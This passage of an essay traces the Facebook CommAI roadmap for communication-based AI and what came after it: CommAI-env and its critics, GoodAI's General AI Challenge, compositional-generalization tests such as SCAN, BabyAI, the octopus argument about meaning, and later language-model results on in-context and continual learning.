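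Repetition also shows how memorization can pass for learning. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot repeat sequences of every length, because it runs out of states to record what it has read. But if the test sequences overlap with those in training, it can look up the answers and appear to have learned repetition. Mikolov and colleagues therefore wanted the Learner to use a Turing-complete system, one that can represent any algorithm, and they suspected it should grow new units as it learned. They admitted they had no concrete proposal for building one.

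### Another blocks world?

By 2015 most AI researchers distrusted toy worlds, and SHRDLU was a large part of the reason. Mikolov and colleagues replied that the programmers of such systems had written all the knowledge by hand, whereas their own proposal scripted only the environment in which the Learner was taught. The Learner was supposed to come out of it able to learn quickly, so that it could then learn facts about the real world from real people.

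They also had practical reasons for using the toy world. Training a system on video would need expensive equipment and a lot of time, and designers would struggle to create sets of related tasks or define success exactly. In the toy world, they could make sure every task had a solution.

This answers the complaint about hand-written knowledge, but it assumes, without evidence from the roadmap, that an ability to learn will transfer from a grid of pears and mugs to everything else. Mikolov and colleagues accepted that experiments would have to settle when the Learner should leave the simulation. They also conceded that a simulation might lead researchers to give too much weight to arbitrary phenomena at the expense of others that are more common in natural settings. For instance, a Learner could spend much of its education on addressing messages correctly, which people seldom find difficult.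 They therefore wanted to bring in human users relatively soon, but not before the Learner could handle basic problems.

They also anticipated the objection that bAbI already offered simple language tasks in a simulated world, and named four differences. The bAbI tasks involve no conversation, keep training and testing separate, were not designed to build on one another, and are scored by accuracy on unseen questions rather than by the number of attempts needed to learn. Baroni and colleagues later wrote that bAbI evaluates text understanding and not compositional learning to learn.

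The results on bAbI support this answer. The first network to pass all twenty tasks failed most of them when it had fewer examples, and a score based on the number of attempts would have reflected that. But the proposed school shares one of bAbI's weaknesses. Scripts generate its lessons too, so a Learner could exploit regularities in the scripts.

### CommAI-env and its first critics

Facebook released software for the roadmap in late September 2016, called CommAI-env, short for "environment for communication-based AI." Clark (2016), in *Issue 9* of his newsletter *Import AI*, grouped it with other new tools for connecting AI systems to simulated worlds. CommAI-env's tasks ranged from keeping silent for a set time to memorizing lists and finding a way through a world described in text.

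Developers had to supply only two functions. One received a bit from the environment and returned the Learner's next bit, and the other notified the Learner of a reward. The tasks arrived in random order within a single session, so the Learner also had to recognize which kind of task it was facing. People could play the Learner too, and the software offered them a scrambled mode that replaced every word with a made-up one so that knowing English would not make the tasks trivial.

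The *CommAI-env* documentation claims that a Learner that solved all the tasks "would have already made great strides" toward the communication skills it would need to learn from people. It does not claim that the tasks cover every skill such a machine needs. The argument is that solving them requires very general learning abilities, and that a system with those abilities could acquire the rest quickly. This treats the tasks as a threshold for general learning, which is a stronger claim than calling them a prerequisite. A system built specifically for these tasks could refute it by solving them without those general abilities.

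Facebook's researchers presented the software at a workshop in Barcelona in December 2016. According to MAIN@NIPS's *Machine Intelligence Workshop @ NIPS 2016* (2016), they wanted to discuss how to make it "the ultimate benchmark for machine intelligence." Several speakers had doubts about an environment made only of messages. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, imagined a machine that has to put down a box of eggs. It asks whether there is a table nearby, learns that there is one to its left, and puts the box there. The table has only three legs, so the box slides off and the eggs break.

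The machine could have asked about the legs, but then perhaps it should also have asked whether the table was solid or on fire. Whoever writes the description decides what matters, and the machine can't notice anything the writer left out. Gauthier and Mordatch preferred a simulated world with physics and pictures, where programmers can show a tilting table much more easily than they can describe one. They still wanted messages between agents to be text, and admitted that any simulation has to leave something out. Their example damages the case for a roadmap meant to teach general problem-solving, because deciding what to pay attention to is a large part of solving a problem, and the "look" command makes that decision for the Learner.

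Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, called the environment both too broad and too narrow. It was too broad because its tasks didn't have to resemble anything people do. His example is a Teacher that usually gives ordinary driving directions but occasionally says to drive until two parallel streets meet. The best Learner in that world would spend time finding out which geometry the Teacher is using, which would only waste time on real roads. Learning to learn doesn't solve this, since a Learner can also acquire learning strategies that suit only an artificial world.

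The bit stream was too narrow because it threw away useful structure. If a picture is 100 pixels wide and arrives row by row, a pixel and the one directly below it are 100 places apart in the stream. A Learner would have to discover that they are neighbors before it could make sense of the picture, which is the kind of extra work the environment was supposed to avoid. Hansen nevertheless thought CommAI-env could be useful, because failures would be easier to diagnose without the difficulties of vision. He asked only that researchers treat leaving out vision as a convenience and not as a principle.

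### Four requirements

In 2017 Baroni and colleagues condensed the roadmap into a short paper. They thought most existing tests of general AI were poorly chosen. Games such as Go and StarCraft were too simple in one way, because they rewarded strategies for a single game, and too complex in another, because anyone entering the field needed a lot of computing power and specialist knowledge. Collecting many games would only produce a "ragtag collection of benchmarks" without a common purpose. They set four requirements instead:

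- The machine should communicate in natural language. The test gives instructions and feedback in simple English, and people can teach the machine more of the language later.
- It should learn to learn, which means getting faster at new tasks because of what it learned on earlier ones. Recognizing a new kind of object from a few pictures doesn't count, because the task of recognizing objects stays the same.
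- It should need fewer rewards over time and learn from other kinds of feedback, such as being told that an answer is wrong or watching another system do the task correctly.
- Its interface should be as general as possible. At each time step the machine receives one bit and sends one bit, with a separate channel for rewards in the early stages.

The language requirement applies to a task's instructions, not its subject. A task about moving a red block over a blue one would meet the requirement if the machine received the instruction in English.

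### The CommAI-mini tasks

They designed five sets of tasks, called CommAI-mini, to show that a very simple test could meet many of these requirements. Each task begins with a description of some strings of capital letters. The description "AB", for example, stands for AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The learner then either answers "true" or "false" to whether a given string matches the description, or writes a matching string itself. It receives a reward and a confirming message if it is right, and a message with the correct answer if it is wrong. The letters change from one example to the next, so remembering that ABAB matched AB doesn't help when the description is LK.

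| Set | Sample description | String to check | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | ABAB | memory for one pattern |
| 2 | FAB or GH or MIL | FABFAB | memory for several patterns |
| 3 | AB and CF | ABCFABAB | a record of which patterns have appeared |
| 4 | not AB and anything | ADFCFHGHADDDB | a check that a pattern is absent |
| 5 | any of the above | none | the ability to write a matching string |

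("Anything" allows any other letters in the string.)

One of the harder examples in set 3 has the description "HL and RM and BT", and the string to check is RMBTBTHLHLBT. A system that had learned the rule could proceed like this:

1. The word "and" separates three patterns, HL, RM and BT. The string may contain only these patterns, and all three must appear.
2. Cut into pairs, the string is RM, BT, BT, HL, HL, BT.
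3. Every pair is on the list.
4. RM appears first, BT second and HL fourth, so the system can tick off all three.
5. The answer is "true".

If the description had "or" in place of "and", step 3 would be enough, and the shorter string RMBTBT would be correct. It fails the "and" version because HL is missing. The learner also has to do all this from bits. At eight bits per letter, the twelve-letter string arrives as 96 zeros and ones, and at first the learner isn't told where one letter ends and the next begins.

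Baroni and colleagues expected that learning some tasks would help the learner learn others faster. A learner that had solved the "or" tasks could already find patterns in a string, so it should learn the "and" tasks faster. Learning to check strings should also make it easier to learn to write them, and vice versa. Researchers can test these expectations by comparing the learner with a copy that hasn't had the earlier practice. Further tasks could build on the same skills, for instance by switching capitals and small letters. The most ambitious would give the learner some strings and ask it to write the description they fit.

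### Why memorizing the answers fails

A small lookup table is enough for the first two sets, as long as the learner makes a new one for each description. The table lists the permitted patterns, and the learner checks every piece of the string against it. For the "and" tasks, the learner also needs to keep track of which patterns it has already seen.

A learner that never discovered the rule would need a very different table, with an answer for every question it might face. There are 26³ = 17,576 patterns of three letters. The number of unordered pairs, for descriptions such as "FAB and MIL", is

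17,576 × 17,575 / 2 = 154,449,100.

A learner that had seen a million of these descriptions would have seen less than 1% of them. With three patterns in the description, there are about 905 billion combinations. Each description also goes with many strings. In the example above, there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to arrange six pairs from the list, and 540 of them contain all three patterns. The rule stays the same length, and a programmer could write it in a few lines.

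The calculation rules out only learners that store each answer separately. Training a neural network on some examples also changes its answers to similar ones, so it might learn to match patterns fairly well from a small fraction of the possible descriptions, without a long-term memory for skills.

A learner can also get some of the answers in easier ways. For the simpler writing tasks, it can copy the first group of capital letters in the description, since AB is a correct answer to both "AB" and "AB or CD". Baroni and colleagues noticed this and suggested asking for two different strings. In the checking tasks, a learner could ignore letter order and check only whether every letter in the description appears in the string. How often this works depends on the false strings, but the paper's samples include only true ones.

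### The predictions

Baroni and colleagues conjectured that existing machine learning methods could not solve the CommAI-mini tasks without "astronomical amounts of training examples." They hoped the tasks would be hard enough to make researchers invent new models. Similarly, according to the CommAI-env documentation, most of its tasks were believed to be beyond the learning algorithms of 2016. These predictions were about learners that start from nothing and receive only bits, unlike later language models, which had learned from vast amounts of text before being given any particular task. *General AI Challenge* (2017) announced a competition that could test the predictions more directly, in an environment its organizers had built on CommAI-env.

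"Astronomical" gives no specific number, so it is unclear how many examples would have proved them wrong. Mikolov and colleagues made a more specific claim in the roadmap that a machine would need a memory for learned skills to combine them. A system that combined old skills in new tasks without such a memory would disprove that claim.

Their timeline was even looser. They expected it to take "years, if not decades" to scale up basic intelligent machines to compete with people. They concluded that any discussion of whether AI would be friendly was premature, because there would be enough time to discuss existential threats later. But years and decades leave very different amounts of time for that discussion.

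## 2016 to 2020: contests, tests of composition and rival starting points

A contest could test whether the CommAI tasks were as hard as their designers expected, and Facebook's researchers were planning one when they presented their software in Barcelona on December 9, 2016. According to MAIN@NIPS, it would have consisted of language tasks that got progressively harder. The organizers told participants that systems could succeed in CommAI-env only if they had the "hallmarks of intelligence," such as combining old skills for a new goal and learning from a few examples. The day ended with a panel that discussed CommAI-env alongside other environments. One panelist, Julian Togelius, had just given a talk on whether video games would be better.

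There is no sign that Facebook ever held the contest. In 2017 Facebook AI Research still named CommAI as its example of long-term, fundamental research on dialogue. By then a company in Prague had started its own contest.

### The General AI Challenge

The company was GoodAI. Its founder, Marek Rosa, who had spoken at the Barcelona workshop, had made his money from the video game *Space Engineers* and put $10 million of it into research on general AI. When Rosa (2017) announced the General AI Challenge that February, he set aside $5 million for a series of rounds and hoped "that we get to general AI before the money runs out." The first round offered $50,000.

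Its subject was gradual learning, which means using old skills to learn new ones faster, without losing the old ones. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, turned this into a condition that can be checked. If ϱ(α, T₃) is the number of steps that an agent α needs to solve task T₃, and α₁₂ is the same agent after it has learned tasks T₁ and T₂, then gradual learning requires

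ϱ(α₁₂, T₃) < ϱ(α, T₃).

A second condition limits forgetting. After learning T₃, the agent must be able to solve T₂ again within a fixed multiple of the time it took before. Feyereisl and colleagues conceded that an agent could meet the first condition without learning gradually. For instance, it might be faster at T₃ only because it had learned from the first two tasks how long to wait for a reward.

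GoodAI built its tasks on CommAI-env but let the agent receive and send a byte at each step instead of a bit. The harder tasks came from CommAI-mini. Feyereisl and colleagues thought these were simple for an educated person but "tremendously complex" for an agent that starts with nothing and rarely gets a reward, so they broke them into micro-tasks that each taught one of the necessary skills. Nobody told the agent when one task ended and the next began. To move on, it had to solve several examples in a row, each within a time limit.

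Entrants practiced on a public set of tasks, and GoodAI then tested their agents on a secret set, so that nobody could win by programming the answers. GoodAI offered $15,000 for the agent that completed the secret set in the fewest steps, within 24 hours. It also offered prizes for the best idea, which didn't need a working agent.

The tasks were hard for people too. A programmer who commented on Rosa's announcement had tried the first task and failed. The rule was to keep replying with one particular character out of ten. A GoodAI employee answered that some of the company's human testers had also got stuck on the early tasks, although every task had been solved by somebody.

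Rosa (2017) reported in September, in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, that more than 500 people from 56 countries had registered. They submitted 13 entries, including eight working agents. None of the agents completed the secret tasks. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the best came close to finishing 25% of them. A jury that included Mikolov didn't choose a winner for the best idea either, and split $7,000 among four finalists.

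This outcome is weak evidence for the prediction that the tasks were beyond existing methods. One finalist had heard of the contest two months before the deadline and worked on his entry in his spare time. The tasks also came in a fixed order, so an agent that got stuck never reached the later ones, and some spent all 24 hours on the first task. GoodAI itself thought the interface had caused unnecessary technical trouble and that some early time limits were too short.

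GoodAI promised to repeat the round in 2018, but its *Round results* lists only one other round, which asked for proposals on how to avoid a race between AI developers. Facebook eventually archived CommAI-env, which was last changed in September 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. There is no known published report of a system that solved the CommAI-mini tasks as intended, starting from nothing and learning from bits and rewards. But few people seem to have tried, so the lack of a solution is weak evidence of how hard the tasks were.

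### The missing lessons

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice criticized the roadmap for not specifying its harder tasks, the Learner's memory, or how the Learner would learn and combine skills. They still thought the roadmap had held up fairly well. They also wanted a map drawn as a network, with arrows showing which advances depend on which others.

GoodAI had already faced this problem. Its specifications gave examples of what the hardest secret tasks might be, including evaluating formulas and answering questions about a world of blocks. The programmer who had failed the first task asked for a set of micro-tasks that would prepare an agent for tasks that hard. The staff member replied that GoodAI didn't have one, and agreed that developing the right curriculum was half the problem.

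The gap matters because the roadmap's main claim was about the connection between early and late tasks. Researchers can test whether learning the "or" tasks speeds up learning the "and" tasks, since both exist, but they can't test whether either helps a machine look after an elderly woman until somebody writes the lessons in between.

### Two tables in a row

Baroni and some of his colleagues meanwhile asked a narrower question about whether ordinary neural networks could do compositional learning at all. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) looked for the simplest possible test. In their basic tasks, the network only has to memorize a table that assigns an output to each of the eight three-bit strings. In one example, table *g* turns 001 into 110, and table *c* turns 110 into 111. The combined task *gc* applies *g* first and *c* second, so the right response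 to 001 is 110 followed by 111.

The eight tables gave 64 ordered pairs. Each network trained on the single tables for a million rounds, then on a mixture of tables and pairs for another million. For every pair, Liška and colleagues held back two of the eight inputs, which gave 128 test questions. A network that computed *gc* by applying *g* and then *c* would get all of them right, because it had already learned both tables.

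Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 networks that differed in their random starting weights. On average, the networks answered 19.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 4.6% for control networks whose codes for the pairs had no consistent relation to the tables. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. The starting weights did not matter. When the researchers retrained one of the most successful networks a thousand times from the same starting weights, the results were as mixed as before, so the difference probably came from the random order of the practice questions.

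Even the successful networks hadn't learned what the codes meant. They could still succeed when Liška and colleagues shuffled the codes, so that "gc" always stood for some other pair of tables, and they did badly on pairs they had never practiced. Apparently they treated "gc" as a single name and used the six examples they had seen to work out which two steps it stood for, whereas a person who knew *g* and *c* wouldn't need any examples.

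Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea of stepping stones. Liška and colleagues trained 7,000 networks on the pairs alone, and 5.55% of these scored above 90%, about seven times the rate among networks that had learned the single tables first. More of the networks trained on pairs alone also failed completely, so skipping the first stage was not simply an improvement. But practice on single tables clearly didn't give the networks a dependable advantage on the pairs, even though the pairs were made up entirely of those tables.

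Networks of this kind had the capacity to represent the solution but seldom learned it from examples. In a separate experiment, Liška and colleagues directly trained the inner units of a similar network to track which table came next. It then answered 96% of all questions correctly, including those about pairs, though it had not practiced any pairs.

### SCAN

A few months earlier, Baroni had published another test, which drew on CommAI more directly. He developed it with Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had also spoken in Barcelona. They called it SCAN, short for a simplified version of the CommAI navigation tasks. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) removed the Teacher, the rewards and the world, leaving only the task of translating a command into a list of actions. The 20,910 commands use a vocabulary of 13 words, and the lists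 are built from six possible actions.

One of the commands is "jump opposite left after walk around left". A system that knew the rules could translate it like this:

1. "After" reverses the order, so "walk around left" comes first.
2. "Around left" means turning left and doing the action, four times over. This gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
3. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before doing the action, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
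4. The answer is the eight actions of step 2 followed by the three of step 3.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, in 180 different designs. Between experiments, they varied the split, the rule that decides which commands are for training and which are for testing.

| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
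| Commands that take 24 to 48 actions, after training on those of up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | about 90% |
| Longer commands with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

On the random split, even a network trained on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840, got about 93% of the rest right. Ordinary benchmarks also split their questions at random, so by that measure the problem would have seemed solved.

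In the last split, the training data included every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only by itself. A child who has learned what "skip" means can skip twice, but almost none of the networks could carry out "jump twice", even though they could carry out "jump" and "walk twice". "Turn left" was much easier, probably because its action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", which gave the networks many more training examples of it.

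Not everybody agreed that the "jump" split was a fair test. A network that has only seen "jump" alone has correctly learned that the word never occurs with others in its training data. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), from Lake and Baroni's own groups, responded with new splits in which every word was familiar from many commands and only the combination was new, as in "jump around right". The networks generalized much better than before, but still not in a way that suggested they had found the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further and argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. It proposed running the task backward, from actions to commands, and found that a network that did well in one direction often did badly in the other.

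Other researchers changed the networks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles word order separately from word meanings. It did much better on "jump" than earlier recurrent networks. Another type of network, which looks at several neighboring words at once, also improved the scores, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), its errors followed no pattern, which suggests that it hadn't fully mastered any of the rules. Builders who know exactly which skill a test requires can design a network around it, much as the stack had helped Joulin and Mikolov's network repeat sequences backward.

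### Learning to combine

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, found a solution by changing how they trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network worked through a long series of short episodes, each with its own made-up language, whereas in ordinary training a word keeps the same meaning throughout. In each episode, it received a few example commands with their translations, and then a new command that combined the same words differently. What it had learned about a word in one episode was useless in the next. The only skill that carried over was working out meanings from the examples and combining them, which is learning to learn in the sense of the CommAI requirements.

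Lake and Baroni created the episodes for SCAN by swapping the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in another. The error rate on the "jump" split fell below 1%, whereas the best network of 2017 had been wrong almost every time.

Lake and Baroni also compared the network with people. Twenty-five participants saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each translated into a row of colored circles, and then translated ten new ones. They were right 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when it chose answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them, and one version got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This is less surprising because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes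 in its training, at about the rate at which people make them.

The early failures therefore show that the usual training didn't make neural networks combine what they know, not that the networks can't do it. The result also counts against Mikolov and colleagues' belief that a machine would need a separate long-term memory for skills, since the transformer has none. But the transformer keeps the new words only while the examples remain in its input, so it can't build on them later, which is what that memory was for.

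The network had also repeatedly practiced the ability that the test measures, and it still got none of the commands right in SCAN's length split, where the answers are longer than any in training. A language model had already solved that split by another method in 2022. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of breaking a command into shorter ones and translating these in order, using each translation to help with the next. Without any change to its weights, the model got 99.7% of the commands right, compared with 16% when the examples showed only ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

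SCAN had been on the web for years by then, so the model could have seen it in training, but the 16% suggests that it hadn't simply memorized the answers. A stronger objection is that Zhou and colleagues showed the model how to take a command apart, which was a large part of what SCAN was supposed to test. Still, SCAN is no longer a task that neural networks can't do.

### Starting from perception and action

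Some researchers thought the programme began in the wrong place. Douwe Kiela and three colleagues gave a ten-minute talk at the Barcelona workshop on "virtual embodiment". They started from evidence in psychology and neuroscience that people's understanding of words depends on what they have seen, heard and done. People connect the word "heavy", for example, with lifting things. The researchers concluded that most AI research would miss much of what words mean because it dealt with only one kind of information, such as text or pictures. They proposed that machines should learn language while seeing and acting in a virtual world similar to a video game. Such a world can be made richer year by year, and an agent's mistakes there, such as falling down the stairs, do no damage.

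Mikolov and colleagues had been willing to add perception later if a machine taught through messages turned out to lack something. Kiela and colleagues argued that perception had to be there from the start, but their paper was a proposal without experiments, so it gave no evidence that the order matters.

In 2019, Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, took a small step in that direction with BabyAI. An agent moves around a grid of rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors to carry out an instruction in simplified English. There are 19 levels. In one of the easiest, GoToObj, the agent and an object appear at random places in one room, and the agent has to go to the object. Later levels add distracting objects, more rooms, locked doors and instructions with several parts, such as picking up a key after opening a certain door. The last level combines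 all of these elements.

Unlike the roadmap, BabyAI defines the steps between its easiest and hardest tasks, and researchers can add their own. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020), for example, added two harder versions of GoToObj. In one, the agent has to open a door to reach the object, and in the other it must first find the key. The paper trained agents on some versions before others to test whether what they learned carried over.

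Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wanted people to be able to teach such an agent in person, so they measured how many demonstrations it needed. A program that could already solve the levels served as the teacher. Even on some single-room levels, the agent needed well over 100,000 demonstrations to succeed 99% of the time. On the last level, it succeeded only 77% of the time after a million demonstrations, though an improved network later raised this to 90.4%. No human teacher would have the patience to give so many demonstrations, and the researchers concluded that existing methods learned far too slowly.

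The comparison with CommAI is less clear-cut than it looks, because BabyAI involves little perception. The agent receives a small grid of codes rather than a picture. The codes give the type and color of the object in each nearby cell, so the designers have already decided what the agent can notice, as in Mikolov and colleagues' world of pears and mugs.

Language models have since done fairly well without any demonstrations. In 2024 the BALROG benchmark tested several of them on BabyAI tasks, with a written description in place of the grid, and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed roughly three-quarters of the tasks. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't measure what newer ones can do. The result shows that a system trained mainly on text can follow instructions about keys and doors without first learning them by moving around, but not whether it could find the key by looking.

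### The octopus and the hill

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more general case against learning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They defined meaning as the relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, including what the speaker wants to achieve. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation.

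They illustrated this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about English or life on land, but it is extremely good at noticing patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

This works for a while. When A describes a sunset, the octopus sends the sort of reply B used to send. When A reports building a coconut catapult, the octopus can answer that this is a great idea. The replies satisfy A only because A reads meaning into them. Then a bear attacks, and A, who has a couple of sticks, urgently asks how to use them for defense. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and B never wrote about anything similar, so the octopus has nothing useful to say.

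Bender and Koller also concluded that rising benchmark scores do not show that researchers are moving toward the right goal. They compared researchers to climbers who get a little higher every day but cannot be sure they are on the right hill. Dreyfus had made a similar point with his monkey in the tree. Bender and Koller's evidence included a test in which a system has to choose the assumption that makes an argument work. The language model BERT scored 77% on it, almost as well as untrained people. Other researchers then found that BERT was relying on cues such as the word "not". When they balanced the test so that these cues no longer helped, its score fell to the level of guessing.

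Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argued that much of a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts, and denied that meaning is mainly a connection to things in the world. For example, most people know what a unicorn is without having met one, and know that it has a horn and would be hard to catch. Text contains much information about such relations, so a system that learns them from text would have part of a word's meaning, though perhaps not all of it.

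A 2021 mathematical analysis by William Merrill and colleagues supported a view between the two positions. Text sometimes states facts about its own meaning. For example, a computer program may include a line asserting that a calculation gives 4, so a reader learns something about the calculation without running it. Merrill and colleagues proved that in simple artificial languages, where an expression always has the same value, enough of these assertions would let a system reproduce the relations of meaning. In languages where the value depends on context, as it does in English, this can become impossible. The proof concerns what is possible in every case, so it doesn't rule out a system reproducing most of these relations in practice.

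The bear example is the weakest part of the octopus story as an argument about real language models. The octopus had only two people's messages, whereas the web contains plenty of advice about bears, which a model trained on it can pass on. Bender and Koller could answer that the model still doesn't know what a bear is, but then the disagreement is about the word "know", not about what the system can do.

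Their point about the hill holds without the octopus. It applies to SCAN, where scores were 99.8% on one split and 1.2% on another, and equally to learning through perception and action. An agent that reaches BabyAI's last level has made progress too, but its score doesn't show whether further progress of that kind would lead to an agent that can work in a real kitchen.

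## 2020 to 2026: language models reach conversation by another route

Developers of language models began with huge collections of text, and the models learned to converse without a scripted Teacher, graded lessons or a toy world. In the 2015 roadmap, such collections came later, and the Learner would master simple commands before it learned to read the web. Mikolov and colleagues added, "incidentally", that a machine that could read might then also learn about words from large amounts of text. In *Large Language Models*, Minaee, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) attributed the general language abilities of such systems to training on massive amounts of text.

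### Prediction first, instructions second

A language model's basic training consists of predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. It is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01.

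Predicting the next word can require many different skills. Suppose a story reads "John left the football in the playground and went home. To get it back, he had to return to the". A network that has learned only which words are common will predict the next word less well than one that keeps track of where the football is. Other texts require arithmetic, translation or some idea of how people answer questions. Nobody has to write lessons or mark answers, because the text already contains the next word. The method also avoids the problem Turing saw with rewards and punishments, that they convey very little information.

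A network trained this way continues texts, but it doesn't necessarily do what people ask. Given the question "How do I boil an egg?", it may add three more questions about eggs, as if it were writing a list. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. People wrote good responses to about 13,000 requests, and the model trained on them.
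2. People ranked several of the model's responses to the same request. A second network learned from the rankings to give each response a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
3. The model then practiced on further requests, with the score as its reward.

People preferred the responses of a model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. The 13,000 written responses added very little to the text the model had already been trained on, so this stage probably did more to direct existing abilities than to create new ones.

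### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in its input, with no change to its weights. If the input is "Lima: Peru, Berlin: Germany, Cairo:", a good model continues with "Egypt". If it is "Lima: 4, Berlin: 6, Cairo:", the same model continues with "5", the number of letters in "Cairo".

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made this ability widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and could switch tasks when somebody changed its input. This mattered at the time because researchers had usually retrained a language model for each new task. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 34.2% when given only the question, 65.5% with one solved example added, and 80.4% with several dozen. The researchers found only 17 of 2,000 such sums in its training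 text, so it hadn't simply memorized the answers. But on five-digit sums it scored 9.3% even with the examples, whereas a person who knows how to carry digits can add numbers of any length. Later models are much better at arithmetic.

While at Facebook, Baroni complained in *Searching for general models that learn compositionally* that machine learning algorithms could solve only "one problem at a time". He thought they lacked compositional learning. In-context learning does some of the recombining that compositional learning requires, but the model doesn't store the new skill and loses it when the examples are removed from the input.

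### Random languages

The example with the cities may not involve much learning, because a model has read many lists of capitals and might only need to recognize the kind of list. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) therefore tested models on simple artificial languages drawn at random.

One of their prompts compares such a language to a house with three rooms. Each room has red or green walls and three portals that lead to other rooms or back to the same one. If the portals are labeled a, b and c, every string of these letters describes a route through the house. The string belongs to the language if the route ends in a room of the right color.

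In one task, the model saw 30 strings of ten letters that belonged to the language, then received the first five letters of another string and had to complete it with up to five more. Random letters worked 53.3% of the time. GPT-5 scored 77.9%, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 82.8%. A very simple program scored 91.7%. It looked for the last five letters in the examples and copied what had followed them, searching for fewer letters if it found no match. The examples contained enough information for a perfect score, because a program that tried every possible house got practically everything right.

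In another task, the model saw a route of 30 letters with the color of the room after each letter except the last, and had to supply the missing color. GPT-5 scored 83.6% from the sequence alone. When Gupta and colleagues explained that a machine with three states had produced it, the score rose to 96.7%, about the same as the score from trying every house. GPT-5 could evidently solve the problem but often failed to work out from the examples what kind of problem it was. The same explanation did not help it complete strings, but the description of the house raised its score to 87.5%. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages, and newer models may do better.

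These experiments are close to the CommAI-mini tasks, but there is no known published test of a language model on CommAI-mini. The nearest is a side check in which Gupta and colleagues gave models the description of a language and asked whether certain strings matched it. The newer commercial models made no mistakes. This suggests they could easily solve much of CommAI-mini in written form, but Baroni and colleagues also wanted the learner to work out the description language, including what "or", "and" and "not" do to a pattern. A language model has already learned these words from English. A fairer test would replace them with invented ones and count how many corrections a model needs before it interprets them correctly.

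*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) gives language models a task like the most ambitious one Baroni and colleagues suggested. The model receives strings labeled 1 or 0 and has to write an expression that matches every string labeled 1 and none labeled 0.

Models struggled with longer descriptions even when they didn't have to guess the rules. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models a grammar and asked whether it could generate a particular string. Each rule replaces one symbol with two others or with a final word, so the model has to search for a sequence of replacements that ends in the string. Standard methods need work proportional to *G*ℓ³, where *G* is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so a string of 50 symbols takes 125 times as much work as a string of 10.

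Most of the models did well on short strings with few rules, but all of them scored close to chance on the larger grammars, which had hundreds of rules. As the problems got harder, the models also wrote less reasoning and switched from working through the rules to guessing. Petty and colleagues tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so the results don't cover current models. They do show that following a description is a matter of degree, since a model can follow a short one perfectly and still fail on a long one of the same kind.

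### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Continual learning means learning new things throughout a system's use without losing old ones. Mikolov and colleagues wanted their machine's long-term memory to make this possible. A translator, for example, would first learn how to add word pairs to its dictionary and then keep adding them. A language model can use an invented dictionary in its input, but its weights stay the same, so each new conversation must include the dictionary again.

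Opinions differ on how serious the lack of continual learning is. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that in-context learning might be enough. If a job involves reading and writing 30,000 tokens a day, an input of 15 million tokens could hold 500 days of work. That only helps if the model can use the whole input, which popular models could not do in the BABILong tests of 2024.

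Some assistants also keep notes in text files and read them later. This partly fits the roadmap, because a text file can store a named plan such as "prepare breakfast". Text files work less well for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily write down.

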